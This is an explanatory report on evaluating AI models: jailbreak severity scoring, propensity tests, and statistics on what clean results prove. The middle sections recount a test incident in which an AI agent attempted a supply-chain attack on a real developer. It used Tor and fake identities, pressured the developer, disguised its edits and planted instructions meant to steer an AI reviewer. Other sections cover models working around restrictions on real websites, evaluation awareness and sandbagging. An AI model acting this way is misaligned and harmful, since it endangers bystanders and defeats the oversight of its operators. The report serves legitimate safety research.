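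For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked more on the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that difference may come from the choice of tests, because OpenAI designed its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models. But it generated half of those prompts with an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training, so it is less likely that Astra did well only because it had learned to recognise familiar attacks. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks to check that its fixes still work.

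Anthropic reported on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that CAISI agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". By then, outsiders had had little time to attack the model, which was public for only about three days before the export controls forced it offline. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to collect possible jailbreaks once the model returned.

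### How serious is a jailbreak?

"Jailbreak" can mean anything from a trick that produces one harmless answer to a method that opens up everything a model can do. Anthropic proposed a way to tell them apart in June 2026, while it was getting Fable 5 back online after a reported bypass, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
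- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

In a hypothetical minor case, a researcher finds a technique that gets a model to explain one known flaw in an old photo-gallery program. Free scanners already detect the flaw, and the explanation would save a beginner only a little time. The technique took months of specialist work to find, usually fails, and is known only to the researcher and the developer. In a hypothetical serious case, someone posts a technique online that gets a model to write working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many kinds of server software, usually on the first attempt. The attacks would save even expert hackers weeks of work.

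| Criterion | Photo-gallery case | Server case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low; slightly better than a free scanner | Very high; speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Zero; works on a single flaw | Very high; works on many kinds of software |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low; needs skill and many attempts | Very high; usually works first time |
| Discoverability | Zero; kept confidential | Very high; already public |

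Anthropic's draft adds up the four scores to give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The server case would be critical, and the photo-gallery case would probably be low. If the scanner's explanation were as good as the model's, the capability gain would be zero and the case would be rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

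Adding up scores could understate the severity of an extremely dangerous jailbreak that is still secret. Anthropic's draft partly deals with this by letting assessors raise the level but never lower it. They can raise it when no quick repair is possible, for example.

Because severity also depends on what existing tools can do, a jailbreak's score can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A lower score makes sense for an old flaw that most people have fixed, but it is less reassuring when the score falls because several other companies have released models with the same dangerous ability.

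A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in finding that the capability gain is small. CAISI and UK AISI would be well placed to check the developer's scores, since they already run the same hacking tasks on many companies' models.

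## Can testing show how a model will act on its own?

Tests of abilities and safeguards begin with a person asking for something harmful. In a propensity test, testers instead give the model an ordinary job, leave a harmful shortcut available, and see whether the model takes it. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, described the field as still "nascent". Such tests have since caught serious misconduct, but they are much worse at showing that a model will behave well, partly because recent models often recognise when they are being tested.

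### How to build a temptation

In an invented example, an agent has to correct a company's payroll before midnight. The records it needs are behind a password, which a colleague has left in a shared file. Using the password would let the agent finish the job, but nobody has given it permission to do so. The tester runs this situation 100 times and reads the transcripts to see what the agent did and what reasons it gave.

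Suppose the agent uses the password in 30 runs. The tester then changes one feature at a time, because changing two at once would hide which one mattered. If the count stays at about 30 without the deadline, time pressure is probably not the cause. If adding a rule against using other people's accounts cuts the count to three, the agent had probably been treating the lack of a rule as permission.

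The result of one scenario could be a fluke, so testers need many scenarios, and they use AI to do much of the work of running them. UK AISI uses its own version of Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model simulates the environment of the model being tested. When the tested model opens a web page or runs a command, the simulating model writes a plausible result, and nothing reaches the real internet.

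Testers can also start an agent halfway through a job, for example one where sabotage is already under way, to see whether it continues. In tests by the AI Security Institute, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 began to sabotage safety research on its own, but Mythos Preview continued existing sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

Anthropic advised caution about its own percentages from these tests because its researchers had looked for striking failures and had often tailored the scenario details to a particular model. Another model might fail just as often in a slightly different scenario that nobody has written.

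### The attack of July 2026

The most detailed evidence about a model's conduct came from an accident in a capability evaluation. UK AISI ran seven models, 122 times in total, to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The cyber classifiers were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 4 says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs.

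XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods. When these failed, it concluded that its target downloaded software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It searched GitHub for related projects and picked one without properly checking that the target used it. The project's maintainer was a real developer who had nothing to do with the test.

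Mythos 5 used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around GitHub's sign-up checks. It then opened an account and proposed a change that would have added malicious code to the project. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that the victim is expected to install. If the maintainer had accepted the change, anyone else who used the software could have received the malicious code too.

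Mythos 5 emailed the maintainer to urge approval of its code change and used several fake identities to add pressure. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct it while trying to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never approved the change, and the agent kept trying until it ran out of tokens. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

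The other eight Mythos 5 runs were less dramatic. In five of them, the agent expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions to steer the review. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were no longer fully independent.

### What went wrong in containment

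UK AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access, so the model didn't have to escape to get online. The institute had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and admitted that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It also had no system for monitoring the runs as they happened. The misconduct began on July 25, and staff learned of it on the morning of July 28, when a general security monitor flagged data leaving through Tor. They shut down every run within an hour.

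Until then, only the caution of outsiders had prevented harm. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer refused to accept it. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said it had been narrowly avoided in several cases. The test had put strangers at risk, which also matters in deciding who should have early access to models.

Some of the instructions also mistakenly barred the agent from a network it had to use to solve the challenge as intended. XenoSpectrum reported that in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with this error, the model tried to attack the forbidden network anyway. A nearly impossible task may well push an agent towards extreme methods, but that can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved with correct instructions. UK AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear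 that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

UK AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved. It had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets a stricter standard for future tests, requiring the test environment to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

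### Replaying the attack with the facts corrected

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". The most innocent explanation is that it thought they were characters in the exercise. If so, learning that they were real should have made it stop. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Anthropic analysed the transcripts separately, and both organisations published their analyses on October 23.

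A model can only handle a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the software around it periodically replaces the full history with a summary. The researchers stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and produced such a summary. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue from the edited summary in a simulation for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person.

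With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but kept attacking. With all 16 additions, it continued in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared an attack. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model still continued in three of 25 runs.

Correcting the model's mistaken belief changed its answers but not its actions, so the belief doesn't explain much of the behaviour. Directly prohibiting the act worked far better than telling the model who would get hurt. GPT-6 Astra had also almost stopped attacking targets outside its exercise once its instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Explicit prohibitions are useful to anyone who runs agents, but they aren't very reassuring, because nobody can list every harmful act in advance.

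The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument across the models. In about 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to the project's file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file because they code with Claude's help. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, even though the year was 2026.

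All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Lack of ability is an unlikely cause, because Mythos 5 made these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

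The replays may show Mythos 5 at its worst, because they begin when it is already committed to the attack. XenoSpectrum's comparison of the two investigations reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their own answers. Asking a model about right and wrong is evidently a poor substitute for observing how it acts.

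### A hundred more scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, UK AISI ran eight models through 100 varied hacking simulations of the kind it had built for Astra. The researchers recorded how far each agent went, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code, and why agents stopped short.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
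|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column changes how some of the scores look. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it ran into obstacles, such as blocked connections, or expected to run into them. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have delivered one. The score for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the test was still unfinished when the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

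These rates are also not forecasts, because they depend a good deal on the details of the set-up and scoring. UK AISI's published September result for Astra, from the same line of testing, was about 12% rather than 32%.

The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

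### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues separate it from the suspicion that the surroundings are simulated, because the two can skew results in opposite directions. A model may attack a target it thinks is fake more freely than a real one, which makes it seem more dangerous than it is. It may also seem safer than it is, if it behaves better than usual because it thinks someone is checking its conduct.

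Astra is the clearest case of the first problem. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. The researchers therefore left Astra out of their main replay results.

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when testers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, or the model may have been able to recognise a test without thinking about it while it worked. By both measures, the newer Anthropic models were much more aware of being tested.

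Anthropic also has an investigator review each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested appears to have influenced a particular choice. Mythos 5.2, released in November, reached that level in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

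The post's main criticism, a reasonable one, is that Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A rate of 43% would be alarming if the model would have stolen passwords without this awareness, but would matter little if it would only have written a slightly less careful email.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. This older figure is not comparable to figures for how often a model acts on that possibility, because considering it is a lower bar.

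A model that can tell when it is being tested may look safer than it is. For example, a hypothetical model might take a harmful shortcut in 20% of runs when it believes the job is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test half the time, testers will see the shortcut in 10% of runs. The company then releases a new version with the same tendencies, except that it suspects a test 95% of the time. Testers now see the shortcut in only 1% of runs, although customers who give the model real work are no safer.

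Comparing only the runs in which the model shows no suspicion of being tested would help, but models sometimes recognize a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. A model could also underperform on purpose, so a low score doesn't always prove low ability.

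### Unintended actions on real websites

Some evidence doesn't depend on a convincing simulation. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. It had:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form when it should not have
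- got round a token or a fee that restricted access to data
- used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that one of the forms was used to send an invented tip to the police. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier hacking incidents, but still cut off live web access in all its internal tests.

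Anthropic chose which cases to describe and left out many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites, so the report can't show how often Claude does such things. But in several of the cases, as in the test results, Claude met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped.

The more serious incidents seem to be rare, at least in the records Anthropic has searched. In four cases Anthropic examined in September, a partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

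### Why misconduct in a test still counts

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers treat misconduct in a test as important evidence, even if the model thought everything was fake. The July incident is a good reason to agree, because Mythos 5 stated that the people it attacked were simulated when they were real. An agent that attacks only what it believes to be fake can still cause real harm if it is wrong. Models make this mistake outside tests too. OpenAI found signs that its models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

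The same faulty reasoning can hide misconduct from the systems meant to catch it. Anthropic found that its monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the September cases, because the model's reasoning presented the attack as legitimate.

A bad test result is more worrying if a similar situation could arise in normal use. The July test combined a hacking assignment, open internet access, disabled classifiers and sometimes an impossible task. Few customers would create that combination, and UK AISI had no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But agents routinely do long tasks with internet access and run into unexpected obstacles.

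More realistic tests would make good behaviour easier to trust. UK AISI has moved towards this with its replays, which start from a real transcript instead of an invented scene, and is working on simulations that models are less likely to recognise as tests. But the most realistic setting is the live internet, where a failed test can hurt somebody, and even a perfect imitation could easily miss a rare behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that control should depend less on testing before release and more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and responding to incidents. Propensity tests would still help under that approach by giving the people who monitor models a list of things to look for, such as an agent that opens a second account to vouch for its own code.

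## What does a clean test result prove?

Suppose a government team tries 1,000 times to get a new model to break into a copy of a power company's network, and every attempt fails. Officials might conclude that the testers found nothing, that the model lacks the ability, that its safeguards hold, or that the company can safely release it. These are four different claims, and each depends on more than the test result.

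| Claim | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The testers found nothing | The scoring would have caught a success |
| The model lacks the ability | The tasks covered the danger, the testers drew out the model's best performance, and the model didn't hold back |
| The safeguards hold | Real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers, and the public version has the same safeguards |
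| The release is safe | The testers checked every serious danger, rare failures are tolerable at the scale of real use, and nothing important changes later |

Testers need a model's safeguards off to judge what it can do and on to judge how well the safeguards work, so one test can rarely support claims about both. Whether a release is safe also depends on how much risk people will accept, which no test can measure.

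Even a clean result can mislead. In 2025, UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose. Its automated monitor found no model that reasoned openly about doing this. But the institute had also confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to, and it acknowledges that its monitor may miss cases. The search is good evidence that the models weren't openly planning to underperform, but weaker evidence that none of them sandbagged.

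### How many failures a clean result can hide

If a model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a clean result would have been less than 5% likely if the true rate were higher.

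| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 30 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But testers would need about 30 million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in ten million uses.

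Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in 10,000 trials, but it would happen about 100 times over ten million uses.

Persistence also helps attackers. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time will almost certainly fail if a tester tries it once, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the company bans the attacker after ten attempts, the chance falls to just under 10%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

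These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 1,000 attempts were ten scenarios, each run 100 times. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the test is closer to ten trials than 1,000, and the upper bound is 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in UK AISI's 100 varied hacking simulations. Even if those simulations were a random sample of such situations, the model could still try this in almost 3% of them.

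The scoring matters as well. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the upper bound doubles.

It is harder to show that test requests resemble real use. Red-teamers choose difficult requests, so their failure rate may be much higher than the rate among ordinary customers. It may also be lower than the rate among criminals, who adapt to the model and share what works. A bound calculated from one group of requests doesn't apply to another, however many trials there were.

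### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers can get more from a small sample if they measure how close each request came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer, even if it had refused when asked once. They then used the ten highest probabilities to project the maximum in a much larger set of requests.

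The projection relies on the highest risk rising in a regular pattern as the number of requests grows. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 1.8 for the riskiest of 100,000. Testers could then forecast that this request has about a 1 in 60 chance of getting a harmful answer, even if they had never seen one in testing.

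Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, but such a forecast is still much more informative than "no failures in 900 requests". Across all their settings for forecasting the worst request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The forecasts apply only if later requests come from the same source as the test requests, so they don't cover attackers who change their approach.

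OpenAI tried to make the test requests more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted the replies that contained any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations to check their forecasts.

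Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21 and concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might fix.

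Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a warning before release is most useful. The simulated conversations also looked much less like tests to a model than traditional evaluations did.

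Governments don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they could use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This is promising for testing chatbots, but agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other tools that change as they work. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

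Other researchers look for rare failures directly:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to make an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity. Researchers collect harmful answers from that version, then correct for how much less likely the original was to give them. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have less than a 5% chance of finding even one such answer in 500 attempts. The method needs access to the model's internals, which government testers of closed models rarely seem to get.
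- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only ordinary queries. They work in stages, keeping the prompts that cause the most extreme responses and generating more like them. If each stage kept the top tenth, four stages would reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They tested this on excessively long and repetitive answers, and they warn that the probabilities apply to their artificial prompts and are not estimates of how often customers would see the behaviour.

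Research on generating realistic examples of rare behaviours is still at an early stage. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of doing this, and none of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until the behaviour appears and then fine-tuning the model on those examples. This baseline is little help to testers who can't find any examples.

### What changes after the test

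Even a perfect test covers only the model and set-up that the testers had. After release, people connect the model to new tools and get better at using it. UK AISI found that the best software outside developers had built to run models as agents by late 2024 raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40% over a basic set-up. The institute also spent two weeks improving one model's set-up for hacking, which raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points.

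The AI Security Institute found that raising a model's token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance on two simulated networks by up to 59%. This required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. A finding that a model couldn't finish an attack can therefore become false when someone spends more money.

Fine-tuning can add skills to a model and remove its trained refusals, so it can weaken claims about both the model's abilities and its safeguards. UK AISI admits that it often can't fine-tune the models it tests and uses less computing power than it could, so it may underestimate their abilities even on the day of the test.

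A clean result for one model can also be a poor guide to the developer's next model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, attacked outsiders in UK AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a developer changes a checkpoint after testing.

Safeguards that pass a test can later fail without any change to the model, because attackers keep looking for new jailbreaks. Someone reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. Developers can also improve safeguards, so a bad result can go out of date as easily as a good one.

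### Do high scores predict real harm?

Most capability evaluations measure what a model does by itself or how well it answers questions. For biological weapons, however, governments want to know whether a model would help a person do dangerous laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, tested something close to this between June and August 2025. The results are in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

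The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and divided them at random. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core series of steps: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

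The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Nobody helped them, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

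This interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its clean result, "no significant difference", therefore came from a weak test.

The trial's other measurements suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial,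 so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. A modest benefit still seems most plausible.

The result surprised people who had followed the models' scores. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records, to predict it. On average, respondents expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. A METR (2026) post by one of the trial's authors reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk.

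AI made a much bigger difference in a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 novices, some with AI and some without. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so newer models can't explain the difference. High scores on written tests seem to predict how much AI helps with other written work, but they are a poor guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

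When UK AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory procedures for recovering a virus, those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of those without it of writing a workable one. In its other internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells. UK AISI has published few details of its laboratory studies, so it's hard to know why the results differ.

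A hacking trial had a similar result. UK AISI commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to run it with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that access to AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by five. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks could show little difference between the groups. The models also refused requests from half of the people with AI, so the trial measured the models' abilities and safeguards together.

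None of these trials can settle how much today's models would help. Three months after RAND's trial ended, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network by itself. How much GPT-5 helped a novice matters less if a newer agent can do most of the work alone.

The biology results are also dated. The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 was released only about two weeks before the trial ended. In mid-2025, UK AISI first saw models beat experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs, but 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded a picture. People have since had more practice with AI, and developers have built better tools for biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed, but also cites research showing that current models can accurately guide a user through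 recovering a live virus. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

New trials would help, but they are hard to fit in before a model's release. According to METR's post, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, during which four new frontier models came out. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. That seems workable for closed models, because developers can tighten safeguards later, but it is much less reassuring for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

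### Why a positive finding usually proves more

If a model takes over a test network once, it has the ability to do so, however many other testers fail to get that result. To prove that the model lacks the ability, testers would have to rule out success with any better instructions, better tools or a larger budget. Similarly, one working jailbreak shows that a model's safeguards can be bypassed, but even a thousand failed attempts don't prove that nobody can bypass them.

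A finding that a model can do something also stays true longer than a finding that it can't. New tools and more computing time can let a model succeed where it once failed, but they don't remove abilities it already had. A successful jailbreak is an exception, because the developer may fix it the next day.

A positive finding can still be wrong, or people can read too much into it. The model may have cheated, or a faulty scorer may have counted a failure as a success. Even a real success may not carry over to the outside world. UK AISI makes this point about its tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers, because those tests are simpler than the real task. One bad act in a strange scenario proves that a model can behave that way, but not that it often will.

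### What a careful report should say

Readers can judge a clean result only if the report gives the version tested, the safeguards in place, the number of separate scenarios and attempts, and the limits on time and computing. The report should also give an upper bound on the failure rate and describe the kind of use that bound applies to. If testers forecast how often a problem will occur after release, they or the developer can later publish the real rate, as OpenAI did with its simulations.

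In its account of Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute explained why the model's failure on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The institute also reported that the model's performance on the institute's cyber ranges was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

For the invented test of 1,000 attempts on a power company's network, a careful summary might read:

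> We tested a checkpoint from 3 May, with its classifiers off and its trained refusals in place. We ran it once on each of 1,000 different networks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, and it did not complete an attack. For networks like these, we can rule out a success rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. In many runs the model was still making progress when it reached the limit, so it might succeed with a higher limit. It also refused 140 of the tasks, and we do not know whether it could have completed them. We did not test fine-tuned versions or try to get past the public safeguards. We will repeat the test if the developer changes the model or gives it new tools.

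## What does government testing add to a developer's own red-teaming?

Some government testing repeats work that developers can do themselves. A developer could run the invented test on a power company's network, probably sooner and more cheaply than a government could, because it already has the model, the computers and the people who built the safeguards. But governments know some things that companies can't, and several kinds of outsiders have found problems that developers missed.

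### How developers test their own models

Developers red-team with their own staff, automated attackers and hired firms. Anthropic generally assesses catastrophic risks on several checkpoints, so its staff can watch a dangerous ability develop during training, while outside testers often start near the end. Its staff can also use a helpful-only copy of the model and read the model's internal activity. They can search the company's records of its agents' actions for incidents like the ones on real websites that Anthropic reported in October.

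Companies can also reassign staff quickly, which a small public institute would struggle to do. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic transferred staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

A developer's internal findings go to people who can act on them. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI added protections against new jailbreaks it had found in its own searches. Government findings can reach the same people, but only as outside advice, and sometimes after most of the work is finished.

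Internal testers work for the company that wants to launch the model, so even if they hide nothing, they can easily be too generous to an argument whose conclusion suits them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that it relied on an internal survey too small and too crudely worded to prove much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

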